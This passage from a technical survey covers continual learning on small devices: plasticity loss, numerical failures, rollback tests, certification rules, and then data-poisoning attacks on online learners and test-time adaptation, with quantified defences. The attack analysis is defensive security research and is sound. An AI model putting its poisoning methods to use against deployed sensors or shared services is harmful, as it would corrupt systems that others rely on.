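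*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that standard networks lose all plasticity within a few million gradient steps. At one gradient step per update, a model updated 50 times a day would take 164 years to reach three million steps, while one updated every minute would take less than six years.

Later work suggests that gradual drift is much less harmful than those tests imply. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, trained a four-layer network to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, repeatedly replacing the labels and retraining. With abrupt replacements, training accuracy fell from 100% to chance level after 50 rounds. When they blended the old labels into the new ones in small steps, the network kept most of its ability to learn, with a minor loss after round 35. They attribute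 this to the best weights moving only a short distance at a time, which lets gradient descent follow them. However, the network saw each set of labels many times, whereas a small device may see each sample only once.

No remedy worked in every case. Penalising large weights, which takes about one extra multiplication per weight, kept a larger image network trainable but did not help the four-layer one. Restarting inactive filters helped moderately on images. It needs an activity counter for each filter, which takes 640 bytes for the 160 filters in the example network. Resetting the whole network restores its ability to learn, but *AltNet* notes that it causes sharp drops in performance.

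The simplest protection for most microcontrollers is to train only a linear classifier on frozen features. *FIRE* cites several works showing that linear networks do not lose plasticity.

### Numbers that grow too large or round to zero

Recursive least squares has a numerical weakness when some kinds of data stop arriving. Each update of its matrix P subtracts an amount in the directions that the new sample covers, then divides the whole matrix by the forgetting factor λ. In a direction with no new data, there is nothing to subtract, but the division continues. With λ = 0.99, 1,000 samples multiply P in that direction by

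1 / 0.99^1000 ≈ 23,000

Suppose P is 0.001 in a direction that only acetone readings reach. After 1,000 ethanol readings, P has grown to about 23, and the gain P/(λ + P) for an input of size 1 in that direction has risen from 0.001 to 0.96. The next acetone reading changes the weight by 96% of the prediction error, so if that reading is noisy or mislabelled, it can overwrite months of learning.

If the run continues, the arithmetic fails. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers hold about seven significant digits. After about 1,650 samples, the growing part of P is so much larger than the rest that rounding can erase the smaller values, and updates may even move weights in the wrong direction. A growing value that starts at 1 exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number after about 8,800 samples, or six months at 50 samples a day.

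A larger λ slows the growth of P. With λ = 0.999, P grows by a factor of only 2.7 over 1,000 samples, but the model also follows drift more slowly. Another option is to set λ to 1 whenever the sum of P's diagonal exceeds a limit. For 64 features, this check takes 63 additions per sample. Directional methods such as *SIFt-RLS* forget only where new data arrive, but require more computation.

Low-precision weights can keep a model from adapting, because small updates round to zero. If 8-bit weights are spaced 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart, an update of 0.001 is less than half a step and is lost. Even 500 such updates in the same direction, which should move the weight by 0.5, leave it unchanged.

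With stochastic rounding, the weight instead moves by a full step with probability 0.001/0.0078, or about 13%, and otherwise stays where it is. After 500 updates, the weight has moved by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. This method requires a random number for each weight and adds some noise. The alternative is to keep a 32-bit copy of the trainable weights, which takes 1.6 kB for the example classifier but 82 kB for the whole network.

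### Testing updates and rolling them back

A stored test set can catch many of these failures, whatever their cause. The device keeps some labelled samples that it never trains on, along with the last classifier that passed this test. After a group of updates, it tests the new classifier and restores the old one if the new one makes too many errors.

With 64 features per sample, 100 test samples take up 26 kB and can be stored in flash. Testing the linear classifier on them takes 38,400 multiplications, or about 2.4 ms on the 64 MHz chip from the earlier energy example. If the device rejects any classifier that makes seven or more errors, it will reject one with a true error rate of 2.3% about 1% of the time and one with a 10% error rate 88% of the time. It will reject one with a 5% error rate only 23% of the time, so small losses in accuracy can go undetected.

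The test set goes out of date. After 3 units of ageing, the correct boundary between ethanol and acetone is at 15, but the stored acetone samples still average 14. The correct classifier would misclassify 84% of them, so the device would restore the outdated model. To prevent this, the device has to replace its test samples regularly. If it receives 50 labelled samples a day and reserves one in five for testing, it can renew the set every ten days, but it has a fifth less data to learn from. Chathoth assigns auditing and rollback to a server, which has more room for test data and old models, but the device then needs a connection to it.

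### Why certification is difficult

A certificate is normally based on tests of one model. After the first update, the device runs a different model. Pavan and colleagues point out that nobody could have tested it before deployment.

Limiting how much an update changes a model can keep some of the original test results valid. Suppose the correct class outscores the next best by m on a test sample. *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition* proves that the prediction stays correct if an update changes every score by less than m/2. In a linear classifier, the change in a score is at most the length of the weight change times the length of the input. Engineers can therefore calculate how far the weights may move before any prediction with a given lead could change.

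Such a limit also restricts how much drift the device can follow. If the means may move by at most 1 unit and ageing shifts them by 0.025 units a day, the device reaches the limit after 40 days and then needs recalibration or a new approval.

### Rules for products that keep learning

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. In these loops, biased outputs influence the input for future operations. Providers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and take measures against any loops that remain. Training on pseudo-labels is a clear example. A less obvious one is a leak detector whose alarms determine which pipes technicians check, and therefore which labels it receives.

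The article in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets no numerical limit. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in its requirements. The Act also calls for providers to monitor their products in use, and its recital on post-market monitoring gives systems that continue to learn as one reason. As adopted in 2024, the Act does not treat changes as a substantial modification if the provider defined and documented them at the first conformity assessment.

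The high-risk requirements do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. These products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review. Machinery will follow a separate route. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, which should also apply by 2 August 2028.

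In the United States, Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets medical device makers get future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission, provided the device remains safe and effective. The Food and Drug Administration's final guidance from December 2024 recommends that a plan include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

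When a device learns from every sample, engineers cannot review each new version of its model. The device's maker would have to specify in advance how far the weights may move, which test each update must pass, and when the device returns to an earlier model, then show that these checks work on the device itself.

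## How can an attacker exploit the updates, and what limits the damage?

An attacker's misleading input can fool a fixed classifier but does not change it. If the device learns from that input, the effect stays in the model and changes later predictions. Researchers call it poisoning when an attacker chooses samples or labels to make the updates harmful.

An attacker can influence the updates without breaking into the device. They can control some of a gas sensor's inputs by releasing vapour near it, and some of its labels by pressing the correction button. If the device learns from its own predictions, controlling the inputs is enough, because the inputs also determine the labels.

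A vandal may want to lower accuracy for every class. Someone stealing acetone may want the device to mistake acetone for ethanol and otherwise work normally, because a general loss of accuracy would attract attention. An attacker can also slow adaptation to real drift, or drain the battery by triggering needless updates. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, add that false drift can waste a labelling budget, because experts spend time on samples that only look informative.

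### How far a running average can be moved

Suppose the device keeps a running mean w for ethanol with step size a, and an attacker supplies a share q of the samples labelled as ethanol. Each hostile sample lies a distance R above the current value of w. If w is already a distance L above the true mean, an honest sample pulls it back by a·L on average, and a hostile one pushes it up by a·R. The two balance when (1 − q)·L = q·R, so w settles at

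L = qR / (1 − q)

An attacker who supplies 10% of the samples shifts the mean by 0.11R, and one who supplies 50% shifts it by R. The table uses the earlier ethanol and acetone example, with R = 3 units.

| Attacker's share of ethanol samples | Shift of the ethanol mean | Acetone reported as ethanol |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.3% |
| 10% | 0.33 units | 3.3% |
| 30% | 1.3 units | 8.7% |
| 50% | 3 units | 31% |

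The step size affects only how fast the mean moves, not how far. With a 10% share and a step size of 0.016, the mean covers 90% of the shift in about 160 samples. A step size of 0.0016 increases this to about 1,600 samples, which leaves more time to notice the attack but also raises the lag behind normal ageing from 0.06 to 0.6 units.

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a closely related model, a detector that keeps the centre of normal data and reports points far from it. They derived bounds for attackers who control all or part of the traffic, and for a detector with a capped false alarm rate. Poisoning works well without constraints, but suitable constraints strictly limit what the attacker can gain. The running average behaves similarly. An attacker who supplies every sample can move the mean by a·R each time, indefinitely, but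 legitimate samples limit the total shift. Tests on recorded web traffic and exploits confirmed that the bounds were tight. Kloft and Laskov also argue that experiments alone cannot establish a security guarantee, because security depends on what could happen, not only on what happens on average.

An attacker can slow adaptation by replaying readings from before the sensor aged. If 10% of the ethanol samples still read 10 units after ageing has raised the true mean to 13, the running mean ends up about 0.3 units too low, in addition to its normal lag. If half of the samples still read 10, it ends up 1.5 units too low.

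An attacker can drain the battery only if updates use a lot of energy. Suppose the CUSUM detector from the earlier example triggers a complete training run that uses 250 J, and an attacker makes 10% of the labels wrong. The measured error rate rises from 2.3% to about 12%, and the detector signals about every 70 samples. At 50 labelled samples a day, this would drain a 13,300 J battery in about two and a half months. Korycki and Krawczyk describe such attacks but did not measure energy. A fixed update budget would limit the drain, but the attacker could use up the budget before real drift occurs.

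### Telling hostile drift from real drift

Ordinary change detectors only test whether the data have changed, so a well-made false change triggers them too. In 2020, Korycki and Krawczyk tested five of them on 12 streams of 1 to 9.6 million samples. Each detector controlled when an adaptive Hoeffding tree was updated. In one set of tests, the researchers mislabeled 5 to 25% of the samples. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 false concepts, each a block of 250 samples consistent with each other but not with the real data.

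Accuracy remained acceptable with 5 or 10% wrong labels but approached random guessing on many streams at higher rates. The false concepts did more harm with less data because they give the classifier a consistent pattern to learn, while scattered wrong labels partly cancel out. 100 blocks contain only 25,000 samples, or 2.5% of a stream of a million, but with enough blocks, accuracy fell below random guessing with all five detectors.

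Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and tests whether its reconstruction errors follow a new trend. It reduces the influence of extreme samples and ignores inputs that resemble noise. It did best on all 12 streams in both sets of tests, but the size of its lead is unclear because the paper defines the robustness score as a loss yet treats higher values as better. With 64 features and six classes, the network and its batch of samples would take roughly 11 to 44 kB of memory, which fits on many Cortex-M boards.

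The false concepts in these tests were short and came from artificial data generators. A patient attacker could instead imitate gradual ageing. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study methods that learn in stages and penalise large changes to the model. They show that no such method can guarantee that the model converges to the right answer if an attacker poisons a fixed share of the stages and shifts the data in a consistent direction. The poisoned data are then statistically indistinguishable from a legitimate change, so the device needs information from outside the stream to tell them apart.

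Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, describe attackers who probe a deployed model and then change only the malicious samples to evade it. In the worst case, these samples become identical to legitimate ones in every feature the model uses. Retraining then fails no matter how many labels are available, so engineers have to find new features.

### One poisoned stage can damage the others

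An attacker can poison a model without knowing anything about it. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker access only to the data of a single training stage. A network learned ten image classes in five stages of two classes each, without storing old samples. In the third stage, the researchers applied a standard image corruption, such as blur, to one of the two classes and left all labels correct.

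The network's final accuracy fell from 60.5% to 46.0%. Accuracy dropped by 18.5 percentage points on classes from earlier stages and by 13.7 points on classes from later stages. The same corruption barely changed accuracy on those classes when a network trained on all ten classes together. The likely reason is that the network trained in stages learned to separate the two classes by the corruption instead of by their content, and had no clean samples of other classes to correct this.

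Making the model resist change shifted damage from later classes to earlier ones. When Pawlak and colleagues increased the penalty for forgetting tenfold, the loss on later classes fell from 12.6 to 7.4 points, but the loss on earlier ones rose from 3.1 to 7.1. Checking accuracy on held-out data from the same stage also failed to reveal the attack, because those data contained the same corruption.

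### Attacks on test-time adaptation

An attacker needs no access to labels, because test-time adaptation learns from unlabelled inputs. Many methods recompute normalisation statistics over a batch, so each input affects how the network processes the others. Attacks since 2023 have needed less and less information to exploit this. The table is based on the comparison in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* by Nguyen and Nguyen (2026).

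| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Access to other users' inputs | Predictions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIA, 2023 | Full | Yes | All, or one class |
| TePA, 2024 | Partial | No | All |
| RTTDP, 2024 | Partial | No | All, or one class |
| FCA, 2025 | Partial | No | All, or one class |
| Sample-wise attack, May 2026 | Original weights only | No | Only inputs with a chosen mark |

In the sample-wise attack, the attacker shares an image recognition service with other users. The attacker's images shift the batch statistics so that the network assigns any image with a certain mark, such as a small patch, to a class the attacker chooses. Other images get mostly normal predictions. The attacker knows the network's published weights but not the adaptation method or its settings.

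When the attacker supplied half of each batch, the classifier assigned the attacker's chosen class to 67 to 97% of the marked images, depending on the dataset, the mark and the adaptation method, compared with less than 4% without the attack. When the attacker's share varied between 10 and 50% but was usually near 10%, the success rate was about 38%. RTTDP and FCA, adapted to the same goal, had success rates below 10%. The mix of predicted classes stayed close to normal, so a check for predictions concentrating on a few classes would probably miss the attack.

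If a personal device processes one input at a time, an attacker's inputs never share a batch with the user's. But if the device keeps running averages of its normalisation statistics, hostile inputs can still shift them, as in the ethanol example. FORGE's averages cover about 640 images, so the effect would last well after the hostile inputs stopped.

Devices that combine their updates can also spread the damage to one another. In *FedPoisonTTP*, Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) simulated ten devices that adapted with TENT and averaged their models. Five were hostile and poisoned half of their own inputs. On images from 100 classes, accuracy on the honest devices fell from 68.1% to 55.2%, barely above the 54.3% of a network that never adapted. With CoTTA, another adaptation method, it fell to 50.7%, below the unadapted network. Honest devices that did not share their models lost only 1.4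 points with TENT.

The damage was greater with small batches, which are common on small devices. Overall accuracy under attack was 63.5% with 200 images per batch and 47.0% with ten. Small batches make the statistics noisier even without an attack, which may explain some of that difference.

All these attacks took place in simulations or on recorded data, and none ran on a microcontroller or targeted a device in the field. The image attacks changed individual pixels digitally, whereas an attacker near a gas sensor can only produce readings that real gases cause. It is therefore unknown how well the published success rates carry over to embedded sensors.

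### Screening samples and limiting each update

The simplest defence is to reject readings too far from the current mean, which limits R. But an attacker can send readings just inside the limit, and as the mean moves, the device starts to reject honest readings on the other side, which then no longer pull the mean back. A better rule accepts every reading but treats any distance above the limit as equal to the limit. The table compares the two rules for a limit of 3 units and honest readings with a standard deviation of 1 unit.

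| Attacker's share | Shift if the device rejects distant readings | Shift if it limits their effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 units | 0.33 units |
| 30% | 1.5 units | 1.3 units |
| 40% | No limit | 2.1 units |
| 50% | No limit | No limit |

With rejection, an attacker who supplies more than about a third of the samples can move the mean as far as they like. Limiting each reading's effect raises this threshold to half. Both rules take one comparison per reading and almost no memory. A device that rejects readings can also count the rejections, which provides a useful warning. If an attacker supplied 30% of the samples, the device would reject 7% of honest readings instead of the usual 0.3%.

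Neither rule interferes much with tracking slow ageing, because honest readings stay close to the mean. After a sudden change, such as a new sensor that reads 6 units higher, a device that rejects distant readings discards 99.9% of the honest ones and practically never adapts. A device that instead limits their effect closes half of the gap in about 65 readings, compared with 43 without a limit. Tightening the limit to 1 unit halves the shift caused by a 10% attacker, to 0.16 units, but increases the lag behind steady ageing from 0.06 to 0.09 units.

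Screening is weaker with many features. With 64 independent features, an honest reading is typically 8 standard deviations from the mean, because small deviations in all the features add up. The limit must therefore be about 10, and an attacker can use all of that distance in one direction. An attacker who supplies 10% of the readings can then shift the mean by 1.1 standard deviations, over three times as far as with one feature.

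EATA and SAR skip images on which the network is uncertain. This screening fails against the hostile images that Nguyen and Nguyen tested, which produced more confident predictions than normal images. When the batch mean was replaced with the median, which extreme values affect less, attacks still succeeded 72 to 84% of the time in tests with ten classes. The median would also take more memory. Computing it over 200 samples of 64 features requires storing all the samples, which take up 51 kB, while running means and variances take up 0.5 kB.

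Slower updates limited the attack better. CoTTA, which averages the model's weights over time, reduced the attack's success rate to about 13%. Varying the hostile images with blurring, cropping and flipping raised it again to about 41%.

### Checking whole updates

A device can also test an entire update and return to an earlier model if the update looks suspicious. Pawlak and colleagues measured how much each training stage changed the network's activations and used a known clean stage to set the alarm threshold. The test detected 80% of attacks that corrupted every class in a stage and 60% of those that corrupted half the classes.

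False alarms were a serious problem, because each one discards what the classifier learned from a clean stage. The test's overall accuracy was 92.3% for the first type of attack and 86.2% for the second, but 92% of the stages were clean, so a test that never raised an alarm would have scored 92%. Per 100 stages, that works out to about six correct and six false alarms for the first type, and five correct and eleven false alarms for the second.

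Hu and Duan compare two consecutive updates in a way that removes the influence of what the model learned earlier. If the difference is unusually large, the device discards both updates, because the comparison doesn't show which one was poisoned. In their experiments on images, this method detected all the attacks when 10 of 100 stages were poisoned. With a pre-trained network, accuracy also stayed close to that of an unattacked model.

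The full method stores 3p² + 2p numbers for p weights. For the example classifier, with 390 weights and offsets, that is 1.8 MB, far too much for a Cortex-M board. Keeping only the diagonal of each matrix would reduce this to about 8 kB, but the result is an approximation. The convergence guarantee assumes that the correct model stays the same, so it is of limited use for an ageing sensor. Replacing the sensor could set off the same alarm as an attack, and the device would then discard the updates it needs most.

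### Trusted readings and other devices

Information the attacker cannot influence can provide a firmer limit. Suppose a gas sensor measures one sealed reference sample of each gas a day. The device averages the last 20 reference readings and never lets its running mean move more than 0.5 units from that average. If ageing adds 0.025 units a day, the reference average lags the true value by about 0.24 units, with a random error of about 0.22. Ignoring that random error, an attacker can hold the running mean at most about 0.74 units from its true value, whatever share of the other samples they control.

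Storing the reference readings takes 80 bytes per gas. The main drawbacks are the need for reference gas and slower recovery from sudden changes, since the mean cannot move far until enough new reference readings have come in. The protection also depends on keeping the attacker away from the reference samples.

Stored training samples are a weaker reference. In Hu and Duan's experiments, replaying clean old samples helped against occasional attacks but did worse than methods without stored samples when attacks were frequent. Samples collected after deployment may also come from an attacker, and replay would then train the model on them repeatedly.

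Similar devices can be used to check each other. Suppose 20 sensors report how far their ethanol means have moved. If one hostile device reports 60 units, the average rises by 3 units. The median, however, stays within the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half of the devices are hostile. Iftee and colleagues tested the harder case of exactly half, and honest devices had almost the same accuracy under all four of the methods they compared for combining models.

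Reporting one number per gas takes only a few bytes, but the comparison assumes that the sensors age alike. In the 12-month test by Wörner and colleagues, even sensors in the same array aged differently. If the server forced every device towards the median, a sensor that had aged faster would lose part of its correction. It is safer to treat a large difference from the median as a reason to inspect the device or measure a reference sample.
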